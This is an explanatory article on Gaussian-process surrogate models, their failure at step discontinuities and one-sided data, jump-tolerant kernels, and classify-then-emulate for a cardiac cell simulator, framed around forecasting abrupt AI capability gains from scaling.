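# Forecasting sudden AI capability jumps with surrogate models: Gaussian processes, thresholds and boundary-first methods

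## Emulators, thresholds and scaling

A surrogate model is a statistical approximation that takes much less time or computing power to run than the process it replaces. Engineers and climate scientists have long used surrogates in place of slow computer simulations. They usually use a Gaussian process, which assumes that a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Many processes violate that assumption at some critical value, where the output jumps. Forecasters of artificial intelligence face a related difficulty, because they predict a large model's abilities from those of smaller models, and some abilities seem to have appeared abruptly as models grew.

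### Simulators and emulators

A simulator is a computationally intensive model that returns an output for each setting of its inputs. A reactor simulator, for example, might take coolant flow and fuel enrichment and return a peak temperature. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) lists climate science, aerodynamics and nuclear engineering among the fields that rely on simulators because experiments there are costly, dangerous or impossible. A single run can take days on a high-performance computer.

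Most of the useful questions about a slow simulator take a great many runs to answer. For example, the standard algorithms for finding which parameter values fit a set of observations call the simulator tens or hundreds of thousands of times (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026, *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*). At an hour a run, 100,000 runs in sequence take more than eleven years.

Statisticians run the simulator at a small number of well-spread settings and fit a surrogate model, also called an emulator, to the results. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) describes an emulator as "a model of a model", because it models a simulator that itself models the world. Fitting one requires only the simulator's inputs and outputs, not knowledge of its inner workings. The statistician compares the emulator's predictions with runs left out of the fit, adds runs if the predictions are poor, and then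 uses the emulator wherever the simulator would be too slow. Its predictions are uncertain at settings where the simulator hasn't been run, so it needs to come with an estimate of its own error. Gaussian processes are appealing in large part because they provide one.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Two ingredients fix it completely. The mean function m(x) gives the expected output at input x before anyone has run the simulator, and many users simply set it to a constant. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance of the outputs at two inputs x and x′, and so determines how much a run at one of them reveals about the other. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, calls the squared exponential kernel the de facto default:

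k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2l²))

Here s² is the variance, which sets how far the function typically varies from its mean, and l is the length-scale, which sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs are nearly unrelated. The correlation between outputs is 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. This kernel allows only functions with infinitely many derivatives, so choosing it means assuming smoothness before seeing any data.

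Now suppose the simulator has run at inputs x₁ to xₙ. Conditioning the GP on the outputs keeps, loosely speaking, only those functions that pass through all of them. The prediction at a new input x₀ is again Gaussian, with

mean(x₀) = m(x₀) + k₀ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

variance(x₀) = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ K⁻¹ k₀

Here y is the column of n observed outputs, and m, without an argument, is the column of prior means at the same inputs. K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between every pair of runs, and K⁻¹ is its inverse. The column k₀ holds the kernel values between x₀ and each run, and the superscript T turns it into a row. The prior variance at the new input is k(x₀, x₀), which equals s² for the squared exponential kernel. The mean is therefore the prior mean at x₀ plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed outputs and their prior means. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction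 that comes from observing the runs.

With a prior mean of zero, s² = 1, and a single run with output y₁ at a distance d from x₀, the predicted mean at x₀ is exp(−d²/(2l²)) times y₁, and the variance is 1 − exp(−d²/l²). At the run itself, the prediction is exact and the variance is zero. One length-scale away, the predicted mean is 61% of y₁ and the variance is 0.63. Three length-scales away, the mean is about 1% of y₁ and the variance is almost 1.

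The variance formula does not include the outputs y, so once s and l are fixed, the error bars depend only on where the runs were. The outputs matter indirectly, because the user normally estimates s and l from them. But if every run lies in a region where the function changes little, the estimates reflect that, and the error bars outside the region are calculated as if the function changes little there too.

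This is why interpolation, predicting at an input with runs on both sides of it, is so different from extrapolation, predicting beyond the outermost run. Gramacy's textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* fits a GP to eight points on a sine wave. The error bars shrink to zero at each point, widen slightly between points and grow large outside the range. Further out, the mean and variance level off at their prior values. Duvenaud's rule of thumb is that one generally cannot extrapolate more than one length-scale from the data. A forecaster can replace the constant prior mean with a trend line, but far from the data the GP then returns that trend, so the forecast's accuracy depends on the trend chosen.

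### Three kinds of sudden change

If you press slowly on a light switch, the lever gives a little, and it springs back if you let go. At a certain force, it snaps across. The force is the input, and the lever's resting position is the output. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour as an input passes a critical value. In this case, the old resting position ceases to exist. The jump is the sudden difference in output. The boundary, or threshold, is the set of inputs at which the output changes regime. It is a single value when force is the only input. If the spring's stiffness can also vary, each stiffness has its own critical force, and the boundary becomes a curve.

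Simulators quite often produce discontinuous output. Ghosh, Gavaghan and Mirams (2018), in *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces*, point out that many nonlinear biological models bifurcate as their parameters vary, which makes their output discontinuous and a standard GP unsuitable.

A "sudden" change can be a discontinuity, a steep but continuous rise, or a change of slope. At a discontinuity, the outputs on the two sides stay apart however close the inputs get. For example, a step function that equals 0 below c and 1 above it never returns one half. A steep but continuous rise passes through every value in between. The logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−(x − c)/w)) climbs from 10% to 90% over a distance of about 4.4w, so with a small w it looks like a step on a coarse plot, and only runs close to c would reveal the difference. A change of slope, or break, is the gentlest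 of the three, because the output is continuous and only its rate of change shifts. If a score gains two points with each tenfold increase in scale and then begins to gain six, an extrapolation of the old line is nearly right just past the break but twelve points too low three tenfold increases later.

Data alone cannot always distinguish a step from a steep rise. *Emergence* (2025) notes that even in physics, the discontinuities of a phase transition exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and simulations of finite systems need careful plotting to show that a transition exists.

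Disputes about AI often fail to distinguish true steps from steep stretches. The forum post *Continuity Assumptions* traces many disagreements about AI safety to which of the two people expect. If the curve is continuous, developers will be able to test safety methods on systems of middling ability, and they may notice the curve steepening in time to slow down. A commenter objected that a continuous climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence within 24 hours would bring none of these benefits. The reply was that developers with sensible oversight could still halt the training partway.

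AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses "discontinuity" in yet another sense, to mean progress substantially above what extrapolating from the past would predict, and measures its size in years of past progress. A continuous curve can qualify. Another forum post, *continuous takeoff is a bad name*, objects to the whole vocabulary. The rounding function is discontinuous, yet anyone can extrapolate it after seeing a few steps. A sigmoid, the S-shaped family that includes the logistic curve, is continuous but notoriously hard to extrapolate without points on both sides of its steepest part. The objection seems right for forecasting, where continuity matters less than whether data from before the change carry any information about where it will come.

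### Compute, loss and scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's later Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, some 1,600 times as much. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Because compute grows multiplicatively, researchers plot it on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. At the current pace, a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months. An ability that goes from nothing to mastery within one tenfold increase will therefore look abrupt on the chart, even though it could take more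 than a year to develop.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for those predictions, so lower is better. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Because the loss averages over a huge number of varied predictions, a sharp gain in one narrow skill barely changes it.

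A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to compute, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or data. A common form for loss is L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where C is the training compute, L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models already trained. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above L₀. Wei and colleagues report that scaling curves for loss span more than seven orders of magnitude, and this wide range is a major reason researchers in this field trust extrapolation.

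People usually care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, which they measure with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. Scores need to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% for questions with four options and close to zero where the model must produce an exact answer. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from law to mathematics, Wei and colleagues found that models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, this means scores stay near chance up to some scale and are clearly above it at larger scales.

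### Training runs as simulator runs

In the analogy with emulation, training compute is the input, capability is the output, and each training run is a costly run of the simulator. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars each, which makes it impractical to train enough of them to trace the curve directly. A scaling law fitted to smaller models is the surrogate. The analogy is inexact in places. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears also depends on factors such as the quality of the training data, so compute is one input among several, and a threshold found for one family of models may not hold for the next.

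Three strategies recur on both sides of the analogy. The simplest is to fit one smooth model to all the data, if necessary using a special kernel that tolerates abrupt change. In *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes*, Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues (2019) prefer a single flexible kernel because they find it burdensome to locate boundaries separately.

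A boundary-first method estimates where the regime changes before it predicts the output. Ghosh and colleagues use a version called classify-then-emulate, in which a classifier predicts an input's regime and a separate regression then predicts the output within that regime.

The remaining strategy is to model an underlying quantity that changes smoothly even when the benchmark score jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example. A hidden score z rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, z = a log C + b, while the benchmark records a pass only when z exceeds a threshold τ. The recorded score jumps from 0 to 1 at log C = (τ − b)/a, although z keeps rising at the same rate. Forecasters who can measure z in small models can fit a and b and extrapolate, but they also need τ to predict the jump. If every model tested fails, the results show only that τ is at least as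 high as the highest z measured. Not every jump can be explained this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases of emergence but not all.

Someone building an emulator can usually run the simulator on both sides of a boundary. A forecaster studying an ability that no model yet has must work with one-sided data, meaning observations from only one side of the boundary, and such data are easy to misread. Word in Context, for example, is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without such a redesign. Before PaLM, the flat scores were equally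 compatible with a threshold just ahead and with no threshold at all. It remains unclear whether AI capabilities cross thresholds as compute grows, and whether a boundary-first method, which in emulation learns from examples of both regimes, can improve a forecast when only one regime has been seen.

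## How a smooth Gaussian process fails on a step function

Suppose a simulator outputs −1 for every input below zero and +1 for every input above it. A statistician runs it at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and gets −1, −1, +1 and +1. The statistician then fits a GP with a prior mean of zero, the squared exponential kernel and a length-scale of 1. This case is favourable because the runs fall on both sides of the jump and have no noise.

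### A step with runs on both sides

The predicted mean is a weighted sum of four bell-shaped curves, one centred on each run. Solving for the weights gives

mean(x) = 3.10 [c(x − 0.5) − c(x + 0.5)] − 0.47 [c(x − 1.5) − c(x + 1.5)]

where c(d) = exp(−d²/2) is the correlation between outputs a distance d apart. The error bars also need a value for the process variance s². The usual choice is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed outputs most probable. For a zero prior mean it equals yᵀK⁻¹y/n, with K computed at s² = 1, as Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) set out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*. Here that is 5.27/4, or 1.32.

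| Input x | True output | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.1 |

The GP's mean is smooth, so it rises gradually from −1 at −0.5 to +1 at 0.5 instead of jumping. At 0.25 it is 0.55, where the simulator would return 1.

The overshoot at 1 has the same cause. At 0.5, the negative curve centred on −0.5 cancels 61% of the positive curve centred on 0.5, so the positive curve needs a height of about 3.1 for the total to reach 1. Further right, the negative curve fades faster than the positive one. At x = 1, the inner pair of runs contributes 1.73 and the outer pair subtracts 0.39, leaving 1.34. Overshoot next to a jump is called the Gibbs phenomenon, and *A shape preserving quasi-interpolation operator based on a new transcendental RBF* (2021) describes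 it as a well-known fault of any global or high-order approximation.

At x = 2.5, one length-scale beyond the last run, the mean has lost 90% of its height and is almost back to the prior mean of zero. It falls this quickly because it is already coming down from the overshoot when it passes x = 1.5. By x = 4 it is within 0.02 of zero.

The largest error in the table is at 2.5, but the GP's error bar there is wide. The prediction at 0.25 is worse in practice because its error is 5.5 standard deviations, which would occur less than once in ten million predictions if the model were right. The standard deviation there is small because 0.25 is close to a run, but being close to a run justifies confidence only if the function is smooth.

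Changing the length-scale doesn't help much. Maximum likelihood gives a length-scale of about 0.8 for these four runs, and the predictions at x = 0.25 and x = 1 would then be 0.56 and 1.31. A length-scale of 0.25 removes the overshoot, but the runs are then so weakly correlated that the prediction at x = 1, midway between two runs that both returned 1, falls to 0.27. The flat stretches need a long length-scale and the jump needs a very short one, but this kernel applies the same length-scale everywhere.

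### When the truth is rougher than the kernel assumes

Statisticians call a model misspecified when it could not plausibly have generated the true function. Most theory on misspecified GPs concerns functions that are rougher than the kernel assumes, but it is still useful here because a step is an extreme case of roughness.

*Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) defines a GP as asymptotically overconfident if its standard deviation shrinks faster than its actual error as runs accumulate. An interval of two standard deviations, or any other fixed number, then eventually excludes the true value. Smooth kernels make this more likely. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that a smoother kernel can give smaller standard deviations, but it does so by assuming a smaller class of functions,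 which makes the true function more likely to lie outside that class.

Estimating s² from the data partly protects against overconfidence. Karvonen and colleagues prove that, for kernels of finite smoothness and runs spread evenly over the input space, the estimate rises when the function is rougher than the kernel implies. The standard deviation can then shrink faster than the error by a factor of at most the square root of the number of runs. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 could therefore make the intervals up to ten times narrower relative to the error. If the user fixes s² in advance, the overconfidence can be much worse.

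The results are worse for the squared exponential kernel, which is infinitely smooth. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (Hadji and Szábo, 2019) studies a close variant with noisy observations and a length-scale chosen by maximum likelihood. For a large class of functions, those whose coefficients in a series expansion shrink at a steady polynomial rate, the probability that the GP's credible set contains the true function tends to zero as the data improve. Widening the set by a constant factor doesn't fix this, but widening it by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size does. The sets are reliable for analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. A step function is far from analytic because it isn't even continuous.

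Most convergence guarantees for Gaussian processes don't cover functions with a true jump. Those in *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (2020) require the true function's smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives it has, to exceed half the number of input variables, and any function that meets this condition is continuous. With one input variable, the smoothness must exceed 1/2, and a step function's is just below that.

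*Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces* (2020) proves that linear estimators can be slower than necessary to learn functions that are smooth apart from a jump along a boundary. GP regression with fixed kernel parameters is a linear estimator, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs with weights that depend only on the inputs. With two inputs, a once-differentiable boundary and smooth pieces on either side, the worst-case squared error of a linear estimator falls no faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations. The best achievable rate is about n^(−1/2). Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes at least a thousand times as much data with a linear estimator, when a hundred times as much could be enough with a better method. Choosing the kernel parameters by cross-validation, which means scoring each candidate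 on data left out of the fit, does not remove this disadvantage.

A user who checks only the predicted mean can miss these problems. In *Kernel Model Validation*, Graziani and Ngom (2025) drew a function from a GP with a rough kernel, fitted a squared exponential GP to noisy samples of it, and found that the predicted mean stayed reasonably close to 80 held-out points. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the squared errors in units of the predicted standard deviations, after allowing for correlations between the errors. For a sound model it should be near the number of points, but it was 129, and a sound model would produce a value that high only about four times in 10,000. A poorly chosen kernel had also slowed one of their optimisation algorithms, which needed 136 iterations to reach its target with a simple fixed kernel and 18 once it could add terms to the kernel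 whenever this check failed.

### Kernels that allow a jump

Mohammadi and colleagues tested standard kernels against three repairs on this same step. The output was −1 or +1 depending only on the sign of the first input, and each input ranged from −2 to 2. They ran the test with two inputs and 20 training points, then with five inputs and 50 training points. For each case they generated 20 different training sets, with the points spread evenly through the input space, and measured the root mean square error at 1,000 test points. The squared exponential kernel and the Matérn 3/2 kernel, which assumes only one derivative, had the largest errors in both cases, so using a moderately rougher kernel did not fix the problem.

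The neural network kernel did consistently well. It is the covariance of the output of a neural network with a single layer of infinitely many random units, each computing an S-shaped function of u₀ + u₁x. The parameter σ₁ sets how large the random slopes u₁ tend to be. When σ₁ is large, nearly every unit switches abruptly close to x = 0. The correlation between two inputs is then close to +1 if they are on the same side of zero and close to −1 if they are on opposite sides, however near they are to each other. In the fits to the step, maximum likelihood set σ₁ to its upper limit of 1,000. When a second, irrelevant input was added, maximum likelihood set the corresponding parameter for that input to 0.01, so the fit recovered the direction of the jump from the data.

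Mark Gibbs (no connection to the phenomenon) derived the second kernel in his doctoral thesis. The Gibbs kernel lets the length-scale vary with the input. For one input, the correlation between x and x′ is

√(2ll′/(l² + l′²)) · exp(−(x − x′)²/(l² + l′²))

where l and l′ are the length-scales at the two inputs. The square root equals 1 when the length-scales match and drops as they diverge. If the length-scale switches sharply from 0.1 to 2 at the boundary, two points on opposite sides have a correlation of at most 0.32, even if they almost touch. Mohammadi and colleagues used S-shaped length-scale functions to produce this switch.

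Warping changes the input and keeps the kernel the same. An S-shaped function M first maps x to M(x), and an ordinary GP then predicts the output from M(x). Suppose M(x) = tanh(10x) in the four-run example. The runs at −1.5 and −0.5 both map to almost exactly −1, and the runs at 0.5 and 1.5 map to almost exactly +1. A smooth curve can easily connect these two well-separated points. The inputs 0.25, 1 and 2.5 all map to within 0.02 of +1, and the GP predicts about 1.00 at each.

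The Gibbs kernel generally beat warping in these tests, and both did best with an arctangent as the S-shaped function. But the tests favoured both methods, because the S-shaped functions had no parameter for position and were all centred on zero, exactly where the jump was. The user also had to specify which input the jump ran along. The neural network kernel is centred on zero too, and it fitted badly when Mohammadi and colleagues moved the jump to 0.5. They restored the fit by replacing x with x − τ and estimating τ along with the other parameters, which gave a value of 0.457. A small error is expected, since noiseless runs can only place a step somewhere between the nearest inputs on either side.

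That last version locates a boundary inside the kernel. Boundary-first methods do this in a separate step, using either a GP classifier or the jump GPs that *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (2025) builds from local models and clustering.

More recent work learns the warping from the data, so the user need not choose a formula for it. A deep GP does this by feeding the output of one GP into another. *Generalized and Scalable Deep Gaussian Process Emulation* (2026) tests a deep GP on a noisy step function whose noise level also varies with the input. The deep GP recovers the mean function much better than two GPs designed for varying noise. The test interval contains the step, so this success, too, is on a jump inside the range of interest.

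### A flat line with runs on one side

Suppose the input is the logarithm of training compute and the output is a benchmark score. Models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP all score 2%. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would score 60%, but the forecaster doesn't know this.

Suppose the forecaster fits a GP with a constant mean estimated from the data. The estimate is a weighted average of the four scores, which are all 2%, so it is 2% whatever the kernel. The residuals (the scores minus the mean) are therefore all zero. The maximum likelihood estimate of s² is a sum of products of residuals divided by n, so it is also zero. The GP then forecasts 2% with a standard deviation of zero at both 10²⁴ and 10³⁰ FLOP.

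Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, show that this is a general problem. When noiseless data differ from the prior mean by a constant, the maximum likelihood length-scale is infinite for a broad class of kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs. An infinite length-scale means that the function is the same everywhere, so the predictive variance is zero everywhere. Two observations are enough for this to happen. It also happens with cross-validation, when the scale and length-scale are estimated together, and with a more elaborate fitted mean function if the data still differ from it by a constant.

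Two remedies keep the variance above zero. One is to assume that the observations contain noise, which is reasonable for benchmark scores, but the resulting variance can still leave out any doubt about whether the flat line stays flat. For example, if the prior mean is known, the prior variance is 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the length-scale is very long, the predictive variance after four observations is about 0.0025 at every input. All of it comes from uncertainty about the line's exact height. The other remedy is to put a prior distribution on the length-scale. Karvonen and Oates find this rather arbitrary, since the choice of prior then determines the answer.

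Real scores would vary slightly, but that would make little difference. If the scores were 1.9%, 2.1%, 1.9% and 2.1%, and the length-scale were one tenfold increase in compute, the fitted s would be 0.26 percentage points. The forecast at 10²⁴ FLOP would be 2.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The true score of 60% would be nearly 300 standard deviations above the forecast.

The forecaster could instead fix the kernel parameters in advance, say with s at 20 points and the same length-scale. The standard deviation at 10²⁴ FLOP is then 15.7 points, which seems more sensible. But it would be the same if the four scores had been 2%, 15%, 40% and 58%, because the variance formula leaves out the outputs. No pattern in the scores could therefore widen the error bar ahead of a jump. Karvonen and colleagues regard this property as clearly undesirable and estimate parameters from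 data for that reason, but estimated parameters are no safer when the data are flat and one-sided.

Checking predictions against held-out data, as Graziani and Ngom recommend, would not expose the problem either, because all the available scores come from the flat stretch, where the GP predicts well.

The special kernels would not either, because each needs data to learn where the output changes. In the neural network kernel with a movable centre, a steep switch at 10²⁴ FLOP and one at 10²⁷ both make the four observed scores almost perfectly correlated, so the likelihood is almost the same for both. A Gibbs length-scale or a warping function that changes only beyond the last run has no effect on the fit. A classifier trained on these models would have the same problem, because its training data would contain only failures.

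### What a better mean function can do

Part of the failure comes from the constant mean, which forecasters don't have to use. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) fits a squared exponential GP to 15 noisy points from a wave superimposed on a straight line. Away from the points, the predictions return to the prior mean of zero and miss the slope. The paper concludes that robust extrapolation would need either a non-zero mean function or a kernel with longer-range correlations, which is good advice when the trend continues.

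For the two-sided step, replacing the zero mean with a fitted line through the origin improves nearby forecasts but worsens distant ones. The line has a slope of 0.33. At x = 2.5, the prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.56, closer to the true value of 1. At x = 10, the prediction is 3.3, which is further from the truth than the original GP's prediction of zero. For the one-sided scores, a line changes nothing because the best line through four equal values is flat.

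A forecaster who suspects a jump can also build one into the mean function. *Physics makes the difference* (2021) proposes replacing the constant mean with a probabilistic model of how the system should behave. *Bayesian Active Learning for Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2022) applies this idea to data with a phase transition. Its mean function follows one power law before the transition and another after it, with a uniform prior on the transition's position. If the data include the transition, they can determine both its position and the shape of the curve after it.

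Data from only one side of a jump can't determine its position or height. Suppose the forecaster is sure that a jump will come and considers every position from 10²⁰ to 10²⁸ FLOP equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The four flat scores rule out everything below 10²³, which leaves five tenfold steps, so the probability of a jump by 10²⁴ is one in five. If the forecaster had set the upper limit at 10³³, the same scores would have given one in ten. The height of the jump would also come entirely from the prior. This is still a better forecast than 2% with no uncertainty, because it allows for a jump. But the scores show only that the jump hasn't happened yet, and a sharper estimate would need another measurement that changes before the score does.

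## Classify, then emulate, in a heart-cell simulator

Ghosh and colleagues developed their classify-then-emulate method for a simulator of a heart cell whose behaviour changes abruptly as drugs act on it. They could run the simulator on both sides of every jump, unlike a forecaster who has data from only one side.

### The O'Hara model

At each heartbeat, the voltage across a heart muscle cell's membrane rises sharply as sodium ions flow in (depolarisation), then returns to its resting level, largely because potassium ions flow out (repolarisation). This rise and return is an action potential. The O'Hara model simulates it with a set of differential equations for a cell in the human heart's main pumping chambers. The output of interest is the action potential's duration, measured from the rise until the voltage is 90% of the way back to its resting level. Drug developers care about this duration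 because a drug that changes it can be toxic to the heart.

Many drugs act on the heart by blocking ion channels, the pores that the ions pass through. Ghosh and colleagues simulate a block by multiplying a channel's maximum conductance by a factor R between 0 (fully blocked) and 1 (unaffected). The factor depends on the drug's concentration C:

R(C) = 1 − Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + IC50ⁿ)

Here IC50 is the concentration that blocks half of the current, and the Hill coefficient n sets how steeply the block increases around that concentration. Laboratory measurements of both vary considerably, so a safety study has to run the simulator for thousands of plausible pairs of values.

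The inputs are four such factors, for one sodium channel, one calcium channel and two potassium channels, one of them hERG. Depending on their values, the cell fails to depolarise and produces no action potential, fires normally, or depolarises and never returns to rest. The model bifurcates between these regimes, and the duration does not change smoothly from one to the next. Where the cell fails, the duration doesn't exist, so any number an emulator returned there would be wrong.

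### From labels to probabilities

Ghosh and colleagues first label every training run "no depolarisation", "normal" or "no repolarisation". This takes no extra work, because the simulator returns either a duration or an error code that identifies the type of failure.

They then fit a GP classifier for each label. An ordinary smooth GP would fit the labels badly, since a label is a step function of the inputs. The classifier instead assumes a latent function g(x), which is smooth and which nobody observes, and gives it a GP prior with mean zero and the squared exponential kernel. A squashing function turns its value into a probability:

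P(x belongs to the class) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

A latent value of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a value of 2 gives 88% and a value of −2 gives 12%. The boundary is where the latent function g crosses zero, so the label can jump while g changes smoothly. This function resembles the hidden score z described earlier, except that g can't be measured, only inferred from the labels.

Fitting g is harder than ordinary GP regression. In regression, each noiseless run gives the function's value at one input, so there are exact formulas for the mean and variance. A label shows only that g is probably positive or probably negative at that input, and there is no exact formula for combining labels. In *Multi-fidelity classification using Gaussian processes*, Sahli Costabal, Perdikaris and colleagues (2019) instead draw thousands of random samples of the unknown quantities. Ghosh and colleagues use a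 faster approximation called expectation propagation, which replaces each label with an imaginary Gaussian measurement of g.

The algorithm takes one run at a time and sets aside its imaginary measurement. It combines the other runs' imaginary measurements with this run's actual label to compute the mean and variance of g at this run's input. It then picks a new imaginary measurement that would have produced the same mean and variance. The measurements usually settle after about 20 sweeps through the runs, and the standard GP formulas then apply. Ghosh and colleagues also tried the Laplace approximation, which was much faster but significantly less accurate.

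At a new input, the classifier gives the latent function g a mean m and a variance v. The probability of the class is approximately Φ(m/√(1 + v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is 2, the probability is 98% when v is 0 but only 84% when v is 3, so uncertainty about g moves the probability towards one half. Far from every run, m returns to its prior value of zero, so the probability returns to one half.

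Each of the three classifiers separates one regime from the other two, and the emulator assigns a new input to the regime with the highest probability. For inputs assigned to the normal regime, a regression GP then predicts the duration. Ghosh and colleagues train this GP only on runs with a normal action potential, so it doesn't have to fit a smooth curve across a jump. Its rational quadratic kernel is equivalent to a sum of squared exponential kernels with many different length-scales. They chose it because they expected the duration to change slowly in the middle of the regime and much faster near the boundary.

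An alternative, fitting one GP to the simulator's output and finding the inputs where it crosses a critical value, can fail at a jump. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) explains why. If the output steps from −1 to +1 and the critical value is 0, the boundary is real, but no input gives an output of 0. A smooth GP still crosses 0 somewhere between the nearest runs, but the location depends partly on the GP's smoothing. The paper adds that reproducing the whole output surface takes many more runs and is unnecessary for someone who needs only the boundary.

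### Placing new runs along the boundary

A run deep inside a regime barely changes the classifier, so a random set of training runs is wasteful. Ghosh and colleagues use active learning, in which the results so far determine where to run the simulator next. They give each candidate input a certainty score:

c = highest class probability − second-highest class probability

If the three probabilities for an input are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the score is 0.95, and another run at that input would add little. If they are 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03, the score is 0.07, and that input probably lies near a boundary.

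Ghosh and colleagues search for inputs with low scores using a particle swarm, a set of candidate points that move through the input space, each heading towards the lowest scores found so far. They stop the swarm once the average score falls below 0.5, because a fully converged swarm would put all the new runs in nearly the same place. They then run the simulator at the final points, add the labels to the training data and start another swarm. In a demonstration with two inputs, they began with 10 random runs and added 10 in each of ten rounds. After the fourth round the new runs began to gather along the boundaries, and most of them ended up where the three regimes meet. The resulting classifier was much more certain than one trained on the same number of random runs.

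Sampling where a classifier is least certain can concentrate runs on one stretch of the boundary and leave few on the rest. To avoid this, Betti and colleagues generate candidates spread along the current estimate of the boundary, then choose a well-separated subset of them. Their classifier is a support vector machine, which draws the boundary with the widest possible margin between the two classes. Their approach often needed fewer runs than existing methods, especially when the boundary was strongly curved or there were many inputs.

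Missing a boundary would be worse. Sahli Costabal and colleagues warn that if the first runs reveal only one of several boundaries, sampling close to that one is very unlikely to find the others. They therefore choose the input with the smallest |m|/√v, which favours places where the latent function's predicted mean m is near zero or its variance v is large. Suppose m is 0.2 near the known boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.5 in an unexplored corner, with a standard deviation of 2. The scores are 1 and 0.25, so the next run goes to the corner. Ghosh and colleagues' certainty score, c, has some of the same effect, because all three class probabilities approach one half far from the data, which makes c small.

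The regression GP has its own active learning scheme. Ghosh and colleagues draw 10,000 random candidates, use the classifier to remove those outside the normal regime, and run the simulator where the regression GP's variance is largest. This tends to place many runs at the edges of the regime, which is normally a drawback but helps here because the duration changes fastest near the edges.

### Accuracy and cost

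For the full problem with four inputs, Ghosh and colleagues used about 5,000 training runs. They chose 500 at random, 1,500 with the swarm and up to 3,000 with the regression scheme. They then tested the emulator on 100,000 random inputs. The simulator took 44.2 hours to run these, or about 1.6 seconds each. They compared the emulator with an older one from their field, which interpolates linearly between entries in a lookup table.

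| | Classify-then-emulate | Lookup-table interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Training time, including the runs | 5.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Time to predict 100,000 outputs | 69 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Inputs assigned to the wrong regime | 1.58% | 13.97% |
| Mean absolute error in duration | 2.87 ms | 17.95 ms |

A normal action potential lasts a few hundred milliseconds, so the average error in duration is around 1%. But this average covers only the test inputs where the cell actually fired normally, so it excludes the errors made when the emulator reports a duration for a cell that failed to.

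The classifier accounts for 4.3 of the 5.5 hours of training because expectation propagation has to invert a large matrix repeatedly. When Ghosh and colleagues trained it on large random sets without a further approximation, training took longer than simulating all 100,000 test points, so the method needed active learning to save any time. Even with active learning, training takes as long as about 12,500 simulator runs, so the emulator saves time only for someone who needs more predictions than that.

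The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding the boundary first. Linear interpolation is a weak baseline, and Ghosh and colleagues did not test a single smooth GP fitted to all the runs. Fitting one would have meant inventing a duration for every failed run.

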